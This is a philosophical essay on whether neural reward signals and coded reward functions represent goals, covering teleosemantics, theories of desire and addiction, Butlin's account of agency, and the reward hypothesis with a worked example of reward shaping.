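When sugar touches a mouse's tongue, a signal reaches the mouse's learning system. The signal might mean that something is sweet, that it contains calories, or that it is good for the mouse's chances of survival and reproduction. It might also just be an instruction to repeat what the mouse did.

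"Do that again" is the directing half of the signal, so it doesn't compete with the other three. Saccharin can't make it false. A mouse that learns to press a lever for saccharin has done what the signal directed, whether or not the accompanying report was true.

Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* describes a similar choice for the reporting half. A rat in new surroundings learns to eat the red things there, which are edible, rather than the blue things, which are not. Millikan determines what the resulting brain signal means by how the rat uses it. The rat uses it to guide eating, which succeeds if the thing is edible, so the signal means "edible". For Neander, the meaning depends on how the rat produces the signal. The rat's detector is working properly even when it responds to a red thing that isn't edible, so the signal means "red".

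On Neander's approach, the tongue's signal represents sweetness, so a response to saccharin is correct and a response to plain water would be an error. On Millikan's approach, the signal represents calories, because the eating it encourages supplies energy only if the food contains some, so the signal is false whenever saccharin causes it.

Taste cells are working properly when they respond to saccharin, as Neander says, but their signal can still be false. If vervet monkeys evolved to call at the slightest hint of an eagle, a monkey that calls at a cloud is also working properly, even though its call is false. The label "calories" is better for explaining why the wiring exists, since a sweet taste without calories presumably did little for the mouse's ancestors. "Sweet" is more useful to a scientist mapping what the cells respond to.

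Papineau argues that a signal's meaning depends on the specific end of the system that uses it, not on survival in general. On this view, the signal doesn't mean "good for fitness", even though the same historical reasoning might seem to support that reading. A thirsty animal's representation of water is accurate if there is water, even if drinking won't save the animal. Likewise, if a mouse eats some sugar and is then immediately caught by a cat, the sugar did nothing for the mouse's fitness, but the signal still represented the calories accurately.

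Fred Dretske saw the same problem in ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that align with magnetic north, which leads them down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. We could say that their magnets misrepresented where there was little oxygen, or that they correctly represented the local magnetic field. Selection favored bacteria that tracked the lack of oxygen, but those were also the bacteria that tracked the field, because they had no other way of finding the mud.

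Dretske's own theory was that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, explains why this leaves the problem unsolved. If "indicating" requires a perfect correlation during learning, a signal has a definite meaning but can hardly ever be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a young mouse's taste signal occurs only with sweet things, of which 95% contain calories and 80% are fruit. The signal then means "sweet", so responding to saccharin isn't a mistake. If a weaker correlation is enough, mistakes become possible, but the theory doesn't determine whether the signal means "calories", "fruit" or "sweet".

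In 1986, Dretske suggested that a signal has a definite meaning only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. This condition would exclude the bacteria, but it seems too strict because it would also exclude innate senses. Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

On Buckner's theory, a representation's meaning depends on the animal's future learning rather than its past. The representation means whatever that learning tends to make it track better as the animal notices its errors. Suppose a mouse drinks saccharin expecting energy, stays hungry and learns to tell it from sugar water. Its representation is getting better at tracking calories, so it already meant "calories", and the first response to saccharin was an error by the mouse's own standards. The gut could supply the correction, since calories in the stomach reduce the activity of AgRP neurons and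 sucralose does not. But Buckner's theory is about what whole animals represent, so it may not determine what a fixed signal from the tongue represents.

| Theory | What the taste signal reports | Is the response to saccharin an error? |
|---|---|---|
| A signal means whatever causes it | Anything that sets it off | No, and nothing else could be |
| Neander | Something sweet | No |
| Millikan and Papineau | Something with calories | Yes |
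| Dretske, with perfect correlation | Something sweet | No |
| Dretske, with weaker correlation | No single answer | Undecided |
| Buckner, for the whole animal | Whatever learning makes it track better | Yes, if the animal learns to correct it |

Shea's later theory probably also favours "calories". In Rupert's summary, a signal's content is the correlation that best explains how the system came to succeed reliably at its task, whether through evolution, learning or keeping itself going. For a hungry mouse, the task is getting energy.

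Rupert objects that cognitive science doesn't mainly explain success, since it also explains delusions and priming effects, such as people being more likely to write "lamp" after seeing "stamp" too briefly to notice it. Shea replies that misrepresentation explains failure in delusions, since patients' lives go badly partly because they misrepresent the world. He thinks the physical form of the representation, rather than its content, explains priming.

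A hungry rat will work hard for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. If the rat's reward signal represents calories, the rat works for something that can't feed it because it has false information. If the signal represents sweetness, the rat is accurately tracking something that does it no good. Both descriptions predict the same lever presses, so the choice between them depends on whether we want to explain the presses or why they are a mistake.

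### Learning as a kind of selection

Garson and Papineau propose that learning by reward is itself a process of selection, and that it creates new functions within one lifetime. This would explain how brains can represent new things, such as traffic lights. Evolution alone could not easily explain this, because recognising traffic lights never helped our ancestors survive.

In a simplified version of their example, a rat has one neuron that responds to red things and another that responds to blue things. Each has a synapse, or connection, onto a third neuron that makes the rat eat. When the red synapse is active, the rat eats and gets food, but when the blue synapse is active, it tries to eat and gets nothing, so the brain keeps the red synapse and eliminates the blue one. The red synapse survived because it caused feeding, so causing feeding is now its function. Its activity represents something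 edible, or something red if Neander is right.

The philosopher Justine Kingsbury objects that selection needs reproduction. Someone who considers two hypotheses and rejects one has sorted them, but the surviving hypothesis has no offspring. Synapses don't have offspring either. Garson and Papineau agree, but they see no good reason to require reproduction. In their view, it is enough that one member of a population outlasts the others because of what it does.

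Garson and Papineau acknowledge that this definition needs further limits. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, but nobody thinks hardness is their function. Learning is a much better candidate for a process that gives things functions, because it keeps connections for their useful effects and so builds up complicated abilities.

On this account, the new functions belong to the learner. The reward circuit plays the part that the environment plays in evolution, by determining which connections survive. Its own function is older and comes from natural selection, so it can differ from the learner's. If a rat learns to press a lever for saccharin, the new connections survived because pressing brought a sweet taste and a reward signal. Their function is plausibly to get the sweet drink, even though the taste circuit that rewarded them evolved to get calories. Researchers therefore have to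 examine what the learner has learned to do, because they can't infer it from the circuit's function alone.

### Why learning might create an agent

Dretske thought that learning also distinguishes actions from mere responses. In Butlin's summary, an output is an action only if an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the world, the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. For example, when a bird learns to eat red pellets, a state of its visual system comes to control its pecking because that state correlated with red pellets and the pellets were good to eat. Dretske would say that the bird now pecks because it "thinks" there is a red pellet in front of it.

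Dennett asked why evolution or a designer couldn't set up the connection just as well. One answer is that far too many things would then count as agents, including thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying by itself and suggests adding that an agent must have some independence from the information that evolution or a designer put into it.

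Butlin also thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it gave each category a probability for each picture, and an algorithm adjusted it using the correct label. It developed internal patterns that correlate with pandas and learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore meets all three conditions but doesn't seem to pursue anything.

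AlexNet was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the right answer and the system's output has no effect on the next input. Calling a panda a bus doesn't change which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward that doesn't reveal the best action, and each action affects the situation that follows.

Suppose a robot has to lift the lid of a box to reach sugar. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the sugar and none for lifting the lid. Once the robot has learned that an open box is worth about 1, lifting the lid produces a positive prediction error, which raises the value of lifting. The robot comes to lift the lid because doing so lets it take the sugar.

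For Butlin, a system is an agent if it has learned some of its responses through a process that is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and that works to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode. He equates having a goal, in this sense, with being an agent. The goal belongs to the whole system because the whole system acts on the world and deals with the results.

This definition excludes some systems that look like agents:

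- A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is usually not an agent, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.
- A program that plans a route on a map from its programmer isn't one either, because it has learned nothing.
- A language model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent even while it writes an essay, because its guesses in training never affected the text that followed.

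Reinforcement learning can supply what such a language model lacks if, during training, the model's earlier words affect its later inputs and the reward depends on the whole sequence.

Butlin says that a trained system remains an agent even after it stops learning, because its outputs still come from the right kind of process. Kenton and colleagues usually conclude that such a system is not an agent, because they require it to adapt when the effects of its actions change. The disagreement is partly about words. A robot with a fixed policy has a goal in the sense that it learned its actions because of what they achieved, but lacks one in the sense that it won't adjust if they stop achieving it. Butlin says that he isn't describing the difference between goal-directed action and habit, so a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer values could still be pursuing a goal in his sense.

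Butlin's view also faces a version of the Swampman problem. An engineer could use supervised learning to train a network to copy every move of a reinforcement learner. On his view, the copy is not an agent, even if it would act identically in every situation. Like function, then, agency in this sense depends on where the behaviour came from, and someone who only wants to predict what the network will do next can ignore it.

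### What the hunger neurons and the line of code represent

The response to high AgRP activity helps a mouse that is short of energy. On Papineau's account, high activity is therefore both a report of a shortage and an instruction to the rest of the brain to get food and save energy. If an experimenter raises this activity in a well-fed mouse by injecting ghrelin, the report is false. This is a better reason to attribute error than prediction alone provides. If we attributed goals only to predict behavior, we could only add a false belief each time the goal predicted the wrong behavior.

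The fall in activity when food appears is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues think that the neurons anticipate the meal. If so, the fall should mean something like "energy is on its way", and this signal should be false when the food is out of reach. Beutler's experiment with caged chocolate fits this reading, because activity fell at first and then mostly recovered. But the meaning depends on how the rest of the brain uses the fall, which is unclear because the mouse goes on to eat after the neurons' activity has fallen.

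The hunger neurons' signal arguably has eating as part of its content, which makes "they want you to eat" more than a figure of speech. But having that content isn't enough for wanting, since a note on the fridge that reads "eat something" has it too and doesn't want anything. The neurons also drive eating without training, and there is no evidence that they learn to fire because of what their firing achieves. On Dretske's and Butlin's accounts, the mouse may therefore be an agent, while the neurons are a part with a function.

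The case for a goal is weaker for the line of code. It has a function only because an engineer assigned it, and the 1 it returns means "sugar" only because the engineer intended that. The 1 makes the robot more likely to repeat its last action, and it would do the same if the engineer had connected the line to a smoke alarm.

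## Does the goal belong to the circuit or to the whole animal?

Some philosophers think only a whole animal can want something. In their view, we don't need experiments to know that hunger neurons don't want you to eat, or that the sentence "the brainstem wants you to eat" is mistaken.

### The argument that parts can't want anything

In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker deny that the brain wants, thinks or knows anything. They compare it to the engines of an aeroplane, which make flight possible even though it is the aeroplane that flies. Similarly, you are the one who wants lunch, though you couldn't want it without a brain.

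The mistake of crediting a part with what belongs to the whole is called the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Smit and Hacker admit in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy* that it isn't strictly a fallacy, because it is a misuse of words rather than a bad argument.

The case against attributing goals to parts of an animal rests on how we use psychological words. If a small girl sees a cat run under the sofa and walks over to look for it, we can say that she thinks the cat is there. Part of her brain can't walk over to the sofa or look puzzled when there is no cat. Bennett and Hacker hold that such behaviour gives words like "think" and "want" their meaning. They conclude that "her brain wants the cat" is senseless rather than false, since nothing could count as a brain wanting a cat.

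By this argument, "the brainstem wants you to eat" makes no sense either. When a hungry mouse digs where its food used to be, the animal is digging, not its AgRP neurons. We should say instead that these neurons make the animal want to eat, which tells us just as much about them.

People usually say that the brainstem wants you to eat when they are contrasting it with you, for example because you are trying to lose weight. That contrast would disappear if "the brainstem" were shorthand for the whole person, as "my brain" often is in "my brain wants chocolate".

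Bennett and Hacker accept that parts can have some psychological properties, since a leg can hurt. But they deny that a part can want something, because they tie the meaning of "want" to the behaviour of whole animals. That link is open to question, because science sometimes changes how we apply a word. Chemists, for example, now identify water by its molecules, where people once relied on its look and taste.

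### Dennett on people and their parts

In 1969, Dennett distinguished two levels of explanation, the *personal* and the *sub-personal*. Suppose Anna leaves her desk at noon. A personal explanation is that she is hungry and wants a sandwich. A sub-personal explanation is that her ghrelin has risen and certain neurons in her hypothalamus have become more active.

Philosophers disagree about what Dennett's distinction implies. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, points out that in 1969 Dennett allowed desires and needs to explain things only at the personal level. On this reading, describing Anna's neurons doesn't explain her reasons in more detail the way that describing the motion of molecules explains the pressure of a gas. "The brainstem wants you to eat" then mixes the two levels, because "wants" belongs to the personal level and the brainstem to the sub-personal.

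Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, thinks that Dennett was defending the use of psychological terms to describe an agent's parts. In the 1960s, psychologists were explaining abilities like seeing depth by dividing them into smaller tasks, such as telling inputs apart, and assigning each task to a subsystem. Critics said that this only explained one intelligent agent by putting others inside it. Dennett replied that this does not lead to an endless regress if each team of parts is less intelligent than the whole it explains, down to parts so simple that they need no psychological description.

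Dennett later said that part of a brain can "sort of" believe something, just as a young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. By the same reasoning, the brainstem might sort of want you to eat. Bennett and Hacker reply that sort-of beliefs could provide only sort-of explanations. They also think the child is a bad comparison because, unlike a part of a brain, she can answer questions about the doctor and point to his office.

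"Sort of wants" is harmless if we can say which features of wanting the part has. The hunger neurons drive the animal to eat, but they aren't known to try another way of getting it to eat when that fails. Saying that the neurons "sort of want" the animal to eat adds nothing to this description, and it may lead readers who don't know these facts to imagine abilities that the neurons lack.

### Figdor's case for taking the words literally

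Biologists write in research papers that neurons have preferences and that plants make decisions. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues in *Pieces of Mind* (2018) that we should take such statements literally. She explains in *1. The Problem*, a blog post about the book, that "prefers" refers to the same capacity whether the subject is a neuron or a person. This is a claim about what the word means, so neurons could still turn out not to prefer anything.

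In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor uses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober to show that a whole and its parts can do the same thing. Planets rotate and so do the nuclei of their atoms, and nobody thinks "rotate" is a metaphor in either case. When the philosopher Luke Roelofs asked whether being part of a larger thinking system might disqualify something from thinking, Figdor said no. So we can't deny that a mouse's neurons want food just because the mouse wants it too.

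We need a way to tell which parts have a given capacity. Physicists can use the equations of angular momentum to do this for rotation, and Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, proposes that mathematical models can do the same in psychology. One such model describes a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence until it reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold makes choices slower but more accurate. Roger Ratcliff developed the model using data from people, but it also fits fruit flies. Figdor takes this as evidence that flies literally make decisions.

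Figdor's example for neurons comes from reinforcement learning. In 1981, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto described a model of learning from prediction errors. They meant it to apply both to whole animals and to the "adaptive elements" inside them. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used the model to simulate the activity of real neurons. If the model captures what predicting is, their simulation supports the claim that some neurons literally predict reward.

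However, predicting isn't the same as wanting, so to apply Figdor's method to "the brainstem wants you to eat", we would need a model of wanting that fits people and then check whether it also fits the neurons. If we define wanting as reducing the gap between an actual level and a target, a thermostat wants things too. Hunger neurons don't seem to qualify if wanting means choosing actions by their expected results. Figdor's method can't determine which model captures wanting, which was our original question.

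In a review of *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova argues that the models are already abstract when scientists apply them to people, so they may never have described what people ordinarily mean by "decide" or "want". The commentary *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) argues that most such uses extend older senses of the words, which may refer only to behaviour. A neuron could then "want" something in one of these senses without wanting it as a person does.

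Figdor seems right that no rule of logic prevents a part from wanting something. We therefore have to judge each part on the evidence, and the evidence that hunger neurons want anything is fairly weak.

### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

A single neuron could in principle have a goal. In the 1970s, A. Harry Klopf, a researcher for the US Air Force, proposed that each neuron is a "hedonist" that seeks excitation and avoids inhibition. His ideas helped inspire Sutton and Barto's early work on reinforcement learning.

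In Klopf's theory, when a neuron fires, the connections that helped make it fire can change for a short time. If more excitation follows, those connections grow stronger and the neuron becomes more likely to fire in the same situation, while inhibition makes it less likely to fire. Each neuron therefore learns from the effects of its own firing, much as a rat learns from the effects of pressing a lever.

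This neuron would pass the test of Kenton and colleagues, which hunger neurons seem to fail. If a surgeon changed the wiring so that firing brought inhibition instead of excitation, the neuron would learn to fire less. Bennett and Hacker would still object to calling it a hedonist, but that description would predict the change in firing, which a fixed list of responses would miss.

Even so, a hedonistic neuron in the brainstem would seek its own excitation, not your eating. It would help you to eat only if the brain's wiring happened to make eating excite it. Showing that a part of the brain has a goal therefore doesn't show that it has the goal we attributed to it.

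### The reward theory of desire

Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and later Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), argue that the animal has the desires and its reward system determines what they are. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024), which proposes changes to the theory, summarises it as the view that to desire something for its own sake is for one's reward system to treat it as a reward. A reward, on this view, is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning signal.

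Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, an inexperienced dancer. His partner moves towards him, he steps back in time and she smiles. If his brain responds to the smile with a positive learning signal, he desires the smile, or something it shows, such as her approval. Juan still has this desire when asleep, because his reward system is still organised so that her approval would produce the signal. Schroeder compares a lasting desire to a light bulb wired to a switch, which stays wired even when the light is off.

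The reward theory is partly a response to the view that desiring something just means being disposed to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds, though he gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. It seems odd to say that he wants the radios on, and according to the reward theory he doesn't, provided that his reward system doesn't treat their being on as a reward.

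According to the reward theory, then, "the brainstem wants you to eat" attributes the desire to the wrong thing. You want to eat, and this is true because of how circuits in your brain respond to food. AgRP neurons would presumably affect how strong the desire is, since their activity changes how rewarding food is.

Some of the evidence for the theory concerns how widely reward signals affect the brain. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* describes an experiment in which Bao, Chan and Merzenich (2001) played rats a tone and then stimulated the dopamine areas of their midbrains. The rats' auditory cortex reorganised and became better at processing tones of that frequency, but not when the researchers blocked dopamine receptors there. Dopamine can therefore improve how an animal processes sounds as well as make it more likely to repeat an action. This makes dopamine a plausible common cause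 of the many effects we associate with reward, but it doesn't show that desire is located in the dopamine system.

People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, often lose their motivation to act, which also fits the theory. But a review of *In Praise of Desire* objects that dopamine may only be needed to turn desires into actions. If so, losing dopamine could stop people from acting even if dopamine doesn't set their goals.

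### "Wanting" without "liking"

The theory also requires desire to be separate from pleasure, and the main evidence for this comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. He uses "liking" for the brain's pleasure reaction to a reward, and "wanting" for a process that makes a reward, or a cue for it, attractive and worth pursuing. The two usually occur together, but experimenters can separate them.

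In a 1991 experiment that Tan describes, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats, which made them seek out and eat food. One explanation was that the stimulation made food taste better. When rats enjoy a taste, they lick their paws and stick out their tongues in a particular rhythm, and human babies and other primates react similarly. But the stimulated rats ate without showing these reactions, so the stimulation seems to have increased "wanting" without "liking".

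Tan also describes a study by Lamb and colleagues (1991), in which heroin users in hospital received the same dose of morphine each day without being told its size. By Wednesday they had a good idea of what they were getting. To receive it on Thursday and Friday as well, they had to press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did this for as little as 3.75 milligrams, a dose that users rated as worthless, but not for salt water. They could evidently tell the two apart, so they probably weren't working just because they hoped for a drug. But the ratings came from a separate study, according to Tan, and a person may feel some relief that doesn't show up in a rating.

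Berridge's "wanting" still happens to the rat or the person, and it does not imply that the circuit producing it has a want of its own. The quotation marks distinguish it from ordinary desire, which can include a plan or a belief about what would be good. Anselme (2016) argues that both "wanting" and "liking" depend on unconscious mechanisms, which is why people struggle to control them.

These results help the reward theory by separating desire from pleasure, but Berridge doesn't accept the rest of the theory. Pober notes that Berridge and Terry Robinson don't share Schroeder's view that the relevant brain structures compute expected and received reward. Anyone who uses their data to support the theory has to reinterpret the data.

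### Frog legs, cocaine and good causes

Pober describes Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting. She tries some at a dinner party to be polite, and loves them. Her reward system was presumably ready to treat the taste as a reward before she took a bite. The theory therefore seems to imply that she already desired frog legs while the thought of them disgusted her. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that she desired tasty food and didn't know that frog legs were tasty. That helps with Marge's case, but it means our reward systems may give us many desires we would sincerely deny having.

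Pober's solution is to identify desires with the rewards the system expects, not the ones it receives. On this view, Marge starts to desire frog legs when her reward system has learned to expect something good from them.

The choice between expected and received reward matters most for addiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a snack gives a reward of 4. The expected reward rises to 4 and stops, because the prediction error is then zero. Now suppose a drug also gives a reward of 4, but acts directly on the dopamine system and keeps the error signal at +1 however high the expectation is. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expected reward rises by 0.1 with every dose. It reaches 14 after 100 doses beyond the point where it passed 4.

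On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, the person's desire for the drug corresponds to the 4, although the 14 drives their behaviour. They use this to help explain why addiction is a partial excuse. They say we would blame a parent who left small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine, but we would blame the parent even more for doing it to watch a football match. The addicted parent's behaviour makes the desire look stronger than it is. On Pober's theory, the desire corresponds to the 14, so this excuse fails.

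The review of *In Praise of Desire* also questions the excuse, because cravings that demand more and more attention are what we would expect from a very strong desire. Arpaly and Schroeder also say that addicts act partly out of habit, but the reviewer replies that people can often stop a habit such as a tic once they notice it, whereas noticing an addiction does little to weaken it. In *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) take a middle position. They think an addict's desire for the drug comes to operate independently, but that people who can't control their dopamine system may still have some control over how it affects their actions.

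The reviewer also suggests that some desires don't come from reward learning. A person might read about a disease in a distant country, judge that curing it would be good, and come to want it cured for its own sake. Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that the person already desired other people's welfare and has only learned a new way to promote it, but we would then need independent evidence that the older desire existed and that the reward system was responsible for it.

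The two versions of the theory also differ on the robot trained with `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0`. Tan argues that a common type of reinforcement learning program can have desires in Schroeder's sense. If so, the robot desires sugar during training, and that line of code helps make this true without having desires itself. When the robot is shipped to a customer without the line, nothing in it treats sugar as a reward. On the original theory, the desire is then gone, even if the robot keeps collecting sugar, whereas on Pober's theory it could remain if the robot still uses its estimates of future reward.

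### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that researchers have given reward two incompatible roles. It has to be both a simple, innate signal that a brain can learn from and what the animal is ultimately trying to get. If the signal is the goal, then science and love are only ways to trigger responses to things like food and sex, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produces the signal. If reward is instead the achievement of goals we acquire, such as proving a theorem, we have to explain how we learned those goals without already having something to aim at.

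De Font-Reaulx thinks the reward signal is evidence about *basic value*, his term for the quantity that the mind tries to estimate and obtain. He compares this to judging how far away a tree is. Light on the retina changes your estimate of the distance, but the estimate is about the tree, not your retina. Similarly, a reward signal changes your estimate of how good something is, but the signal isn't what you are after.

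The objection about the button applies less to Arpaly and Schroeder than it may seem. On their theory, Juan desires his partner's approval because his reward system treats it as a reward, and he needn't desire the dopamine. Their disagreement with de Font-Reaulx is about whether the reward system can be wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that its responses settle what Juan desires for its own sake, while de Font-Reaulx holds that they are only evidence about what is worth having and can mislead.

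Suppose you want a doughnut, read on the label that it contains 600 calories, and then want it less. On the reward theory, the label doesn't change how your reward system would respond to the taste, so your desire for something sweet is as strong as before. But you also want to stay healthy, and you now know that the doughnut conflicts with this. If the sweetness counts for +8 and the worry about your health for –5, your overall inclination to eat it is +3.

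On de Font-Reaulx's theory, the memory of past doughnuts and the label are both evidence of the doughnut's basic value. From memory you estimate 8, and after reading the label you revise the estimate to 3, so no second desire has to override the first. If the doughnut still tempts you, the temptation is like an optical illusion in which one line still looks longer than another after you have measured them.

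Both theories predict that you will be less likely to eat the doughnut, so it is hard to tell which is right by watching people read labels. They differ about what you give up if you don't eat it. On the reward theory, you have frustrated a real desire for the sake of another. If de Font-Reaulx is right and your new estimate is accurate, you have given up something worth only 3, and your earlier estimate was 5 too high.

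People might learn basic value from reward signals by correcting prediction errors, but only if the signals are right on average. If a food's basic value is 2 and its signals vary evenly between 0 and 4, the estimate will end up close to 2. If the food is a doughnut whose sweetness always produces a signal of 8, the estimate will approach 8 and stay there, however many doughnuts you eat. You would need another source of information, such as the label, to correct it.

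It is less clear what makes 2 the right answer. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in regulating motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes our estimates of it accurate. He imagines a man called Kurt who tries to maximise holiness. We can explain everything Kurt does even if nothing is holy. But if nothing outside Kurt's mind corresponds to holiness, it is hard to see how his reward signals could be misleading evidence about it. The theory needs a further standard of accuracy, which might come from what the signals evolved to do.

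With such a standard, the theory gives a sensible account of hunger. A patient who mustn't eat before an operation may be very hungry that morning. De Font-Reaulx's theory suggests that the hunger is evidence that eating would be good, which is usually reliable but wrong on this occasion, and that the patient has a good reason to disregard it. Someone else might say that the patient's brainstem wants breakfast and the patient doesn't.

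## What outcome does a reward function written in code specify?

Nobody has found and written down the reward function in a mouse's brain, but anyone with access to a robot's code can read the robot's in full. On one view, the robot's reward function is its goal, so reading the code settles the question. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto come close to this view in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. They write that the reward signal communicates to the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program also rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game.

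However, we can only work out what a robot should do to "get as much reward as possible" if we know what brings the most reward, and we often can't tell that from the reward function alone.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis equates pursuing a goal with maximising expected total reward, but it is too vague to prove because it doesn't define a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything an agent observes and does, in order. Because the world involves chance, the preferences must also rank gambles, such as an even chance of either of two histories.

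They then ask when a reward function and a discount can rank everything in the same order as the preferences. For the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the latest step, they prove that this is possible exactly when the preferences obey five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
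|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Serving both justice and mercy, with no way to compare them |
| Transitivity | If an apple is better than a banana, and a banana better than chocolate, an apple is better than chocolate | Preferring each of three rooms to the next, in a circle |
| Independence | If an apple is better than a banana, a coin toss for an apple or chocolate is better than the same toss for a banana or chocolate | Tidying as much as possible within a limit on average breakages |
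| Continuity | If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana | Safety that outranks any amount of tidying |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference between them by that step's discount | Turning left in one room and right in the other, in either order |

Independence is the least obvious of the first four. Suppose a robot should tidy as much as it can while breaking no more than half an item on average. A careful plan tidies 3 items and breaks none. A hasty plan tidies 5 but breaks 1, which is over the limit, so the careful plan is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot runs at all. The hasty plan then breaks half an item on average, which is within the limit, and tidies 2.5, compared with 1.5 for the careful plan, so the hasty plan is better. The coin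 toss affects both plans equally but reverses their ranking, which violates independence, so no reward function can express this goal.

The fifth axiom rules out goals in which an earlier step changes what is worth doing later. If the robot has to turn different ways in two rooms, then turning right in the second room is better than turning left if it turned left in the first, and worse if it turned right. A discount can shrink the difference in value between two futures, but it can't reverse which is better. A designer can often meet the axiom by adding the robot's earlier choice to the description of its situation. The first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is then how much that step improves the history so far.

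The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is different from how they pursue it, so someone may have a goal that satisfies the axioms but pursue it irrationally.

In one version of the theorem, the preferences belong to the agent, and in the other they belong to a designer who wants the agent to do something. The reward function is only a way of writing the preferences down, and they don't belong to it in either version.

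### Goals that may not fit into one number

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to taking the reward hypothesis for granted. Expressing a goal as a reward function forces it to obey all five axioms, and they doubt that this is always appropriate. Their main concern is completeness. The philosopher Ruth Chang points out that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, may likewise be comparable only in some respects. If two things have no common scale, a reward function will impose one. Abel and his co-authors don't want to abandon reward, but they suggest that researchers learn what the axioms exclude and consider other ways of stating a goal, such as constraints or logical rules.

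Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) raise a different problem for animals in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. A reward function takes a description of the situation as input, and they argue that this description depends on the goal. Someone crossing a busy road needs to know where the crossing is and what the signal shows, while someone hailing a taxi needs to know which passing cars are free taxis.

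These warnings are useful to a designer who starts with a goal and looks for a reward function to express it, but they matter less if we start with the reward function. The line `reward = 1 if sugar_detected else 0`, together with a discount, ranks all histories by their total discounted reward, and any such ranking satisfies the five axioms. So every reward function expresses some set of preferences, although it may be hard to see which.

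### Why the numbers don't reveal the outcome

Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They compare rewards to the words of a sentence, and take the meaning of a reward function to be the order in which it ranks policies. Two reward functions with different numbers can therefore mean the same thing, just as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" describe nearly the same goal.

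A robot learning to escape from a maze, for example, often gets a reward of –1 for every step until it is out. It never receives a positive reward, and the numbers don't refer to the exit, but the best policy is to leave as fast as possible. If the designer adds 2 to each of these rewards, every step in the maze gives a reward of +1, and the best policy is to stay inside forever.

Designers often add extra rewards on purpose, because a learner may otherwise wander about for a long time before it earns anything. This is called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do it without changing the best policy. The designer gives each place s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount:

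extra reward = γΦ(s′) – Φ(s)

Suppose a robot starts at A, from which it can only go to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal G, where the episode ends. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching G and nothing for any other move. The discount factor is 0.9, and the designer gives B a potential of 5 and A and G a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
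| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 – 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 – 5 = –5 | –4 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 – 5 = –5 | –5 |

The best policy is still to go to G. The route from A through B to G is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (–4) = 0.9, the same as under the original rewards. Going from A to B and back is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (–5) = 0, however often the robot does it. Yet someone who saw only the totals would probably guess that the designer wanted the robot to visit B and avoid G.

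The robot receives an extra 4.5 when it arrives at B and loses 5 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is worth 4.5 at the time of arrival, so the two cancel. The same thing happens at every place on every route, so all routes from the same starting point gain or lose the same amount and stay in the same order. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares these potentials to the ones in physics. A walker who climbs a hill and returns to the starting point has gained no height.

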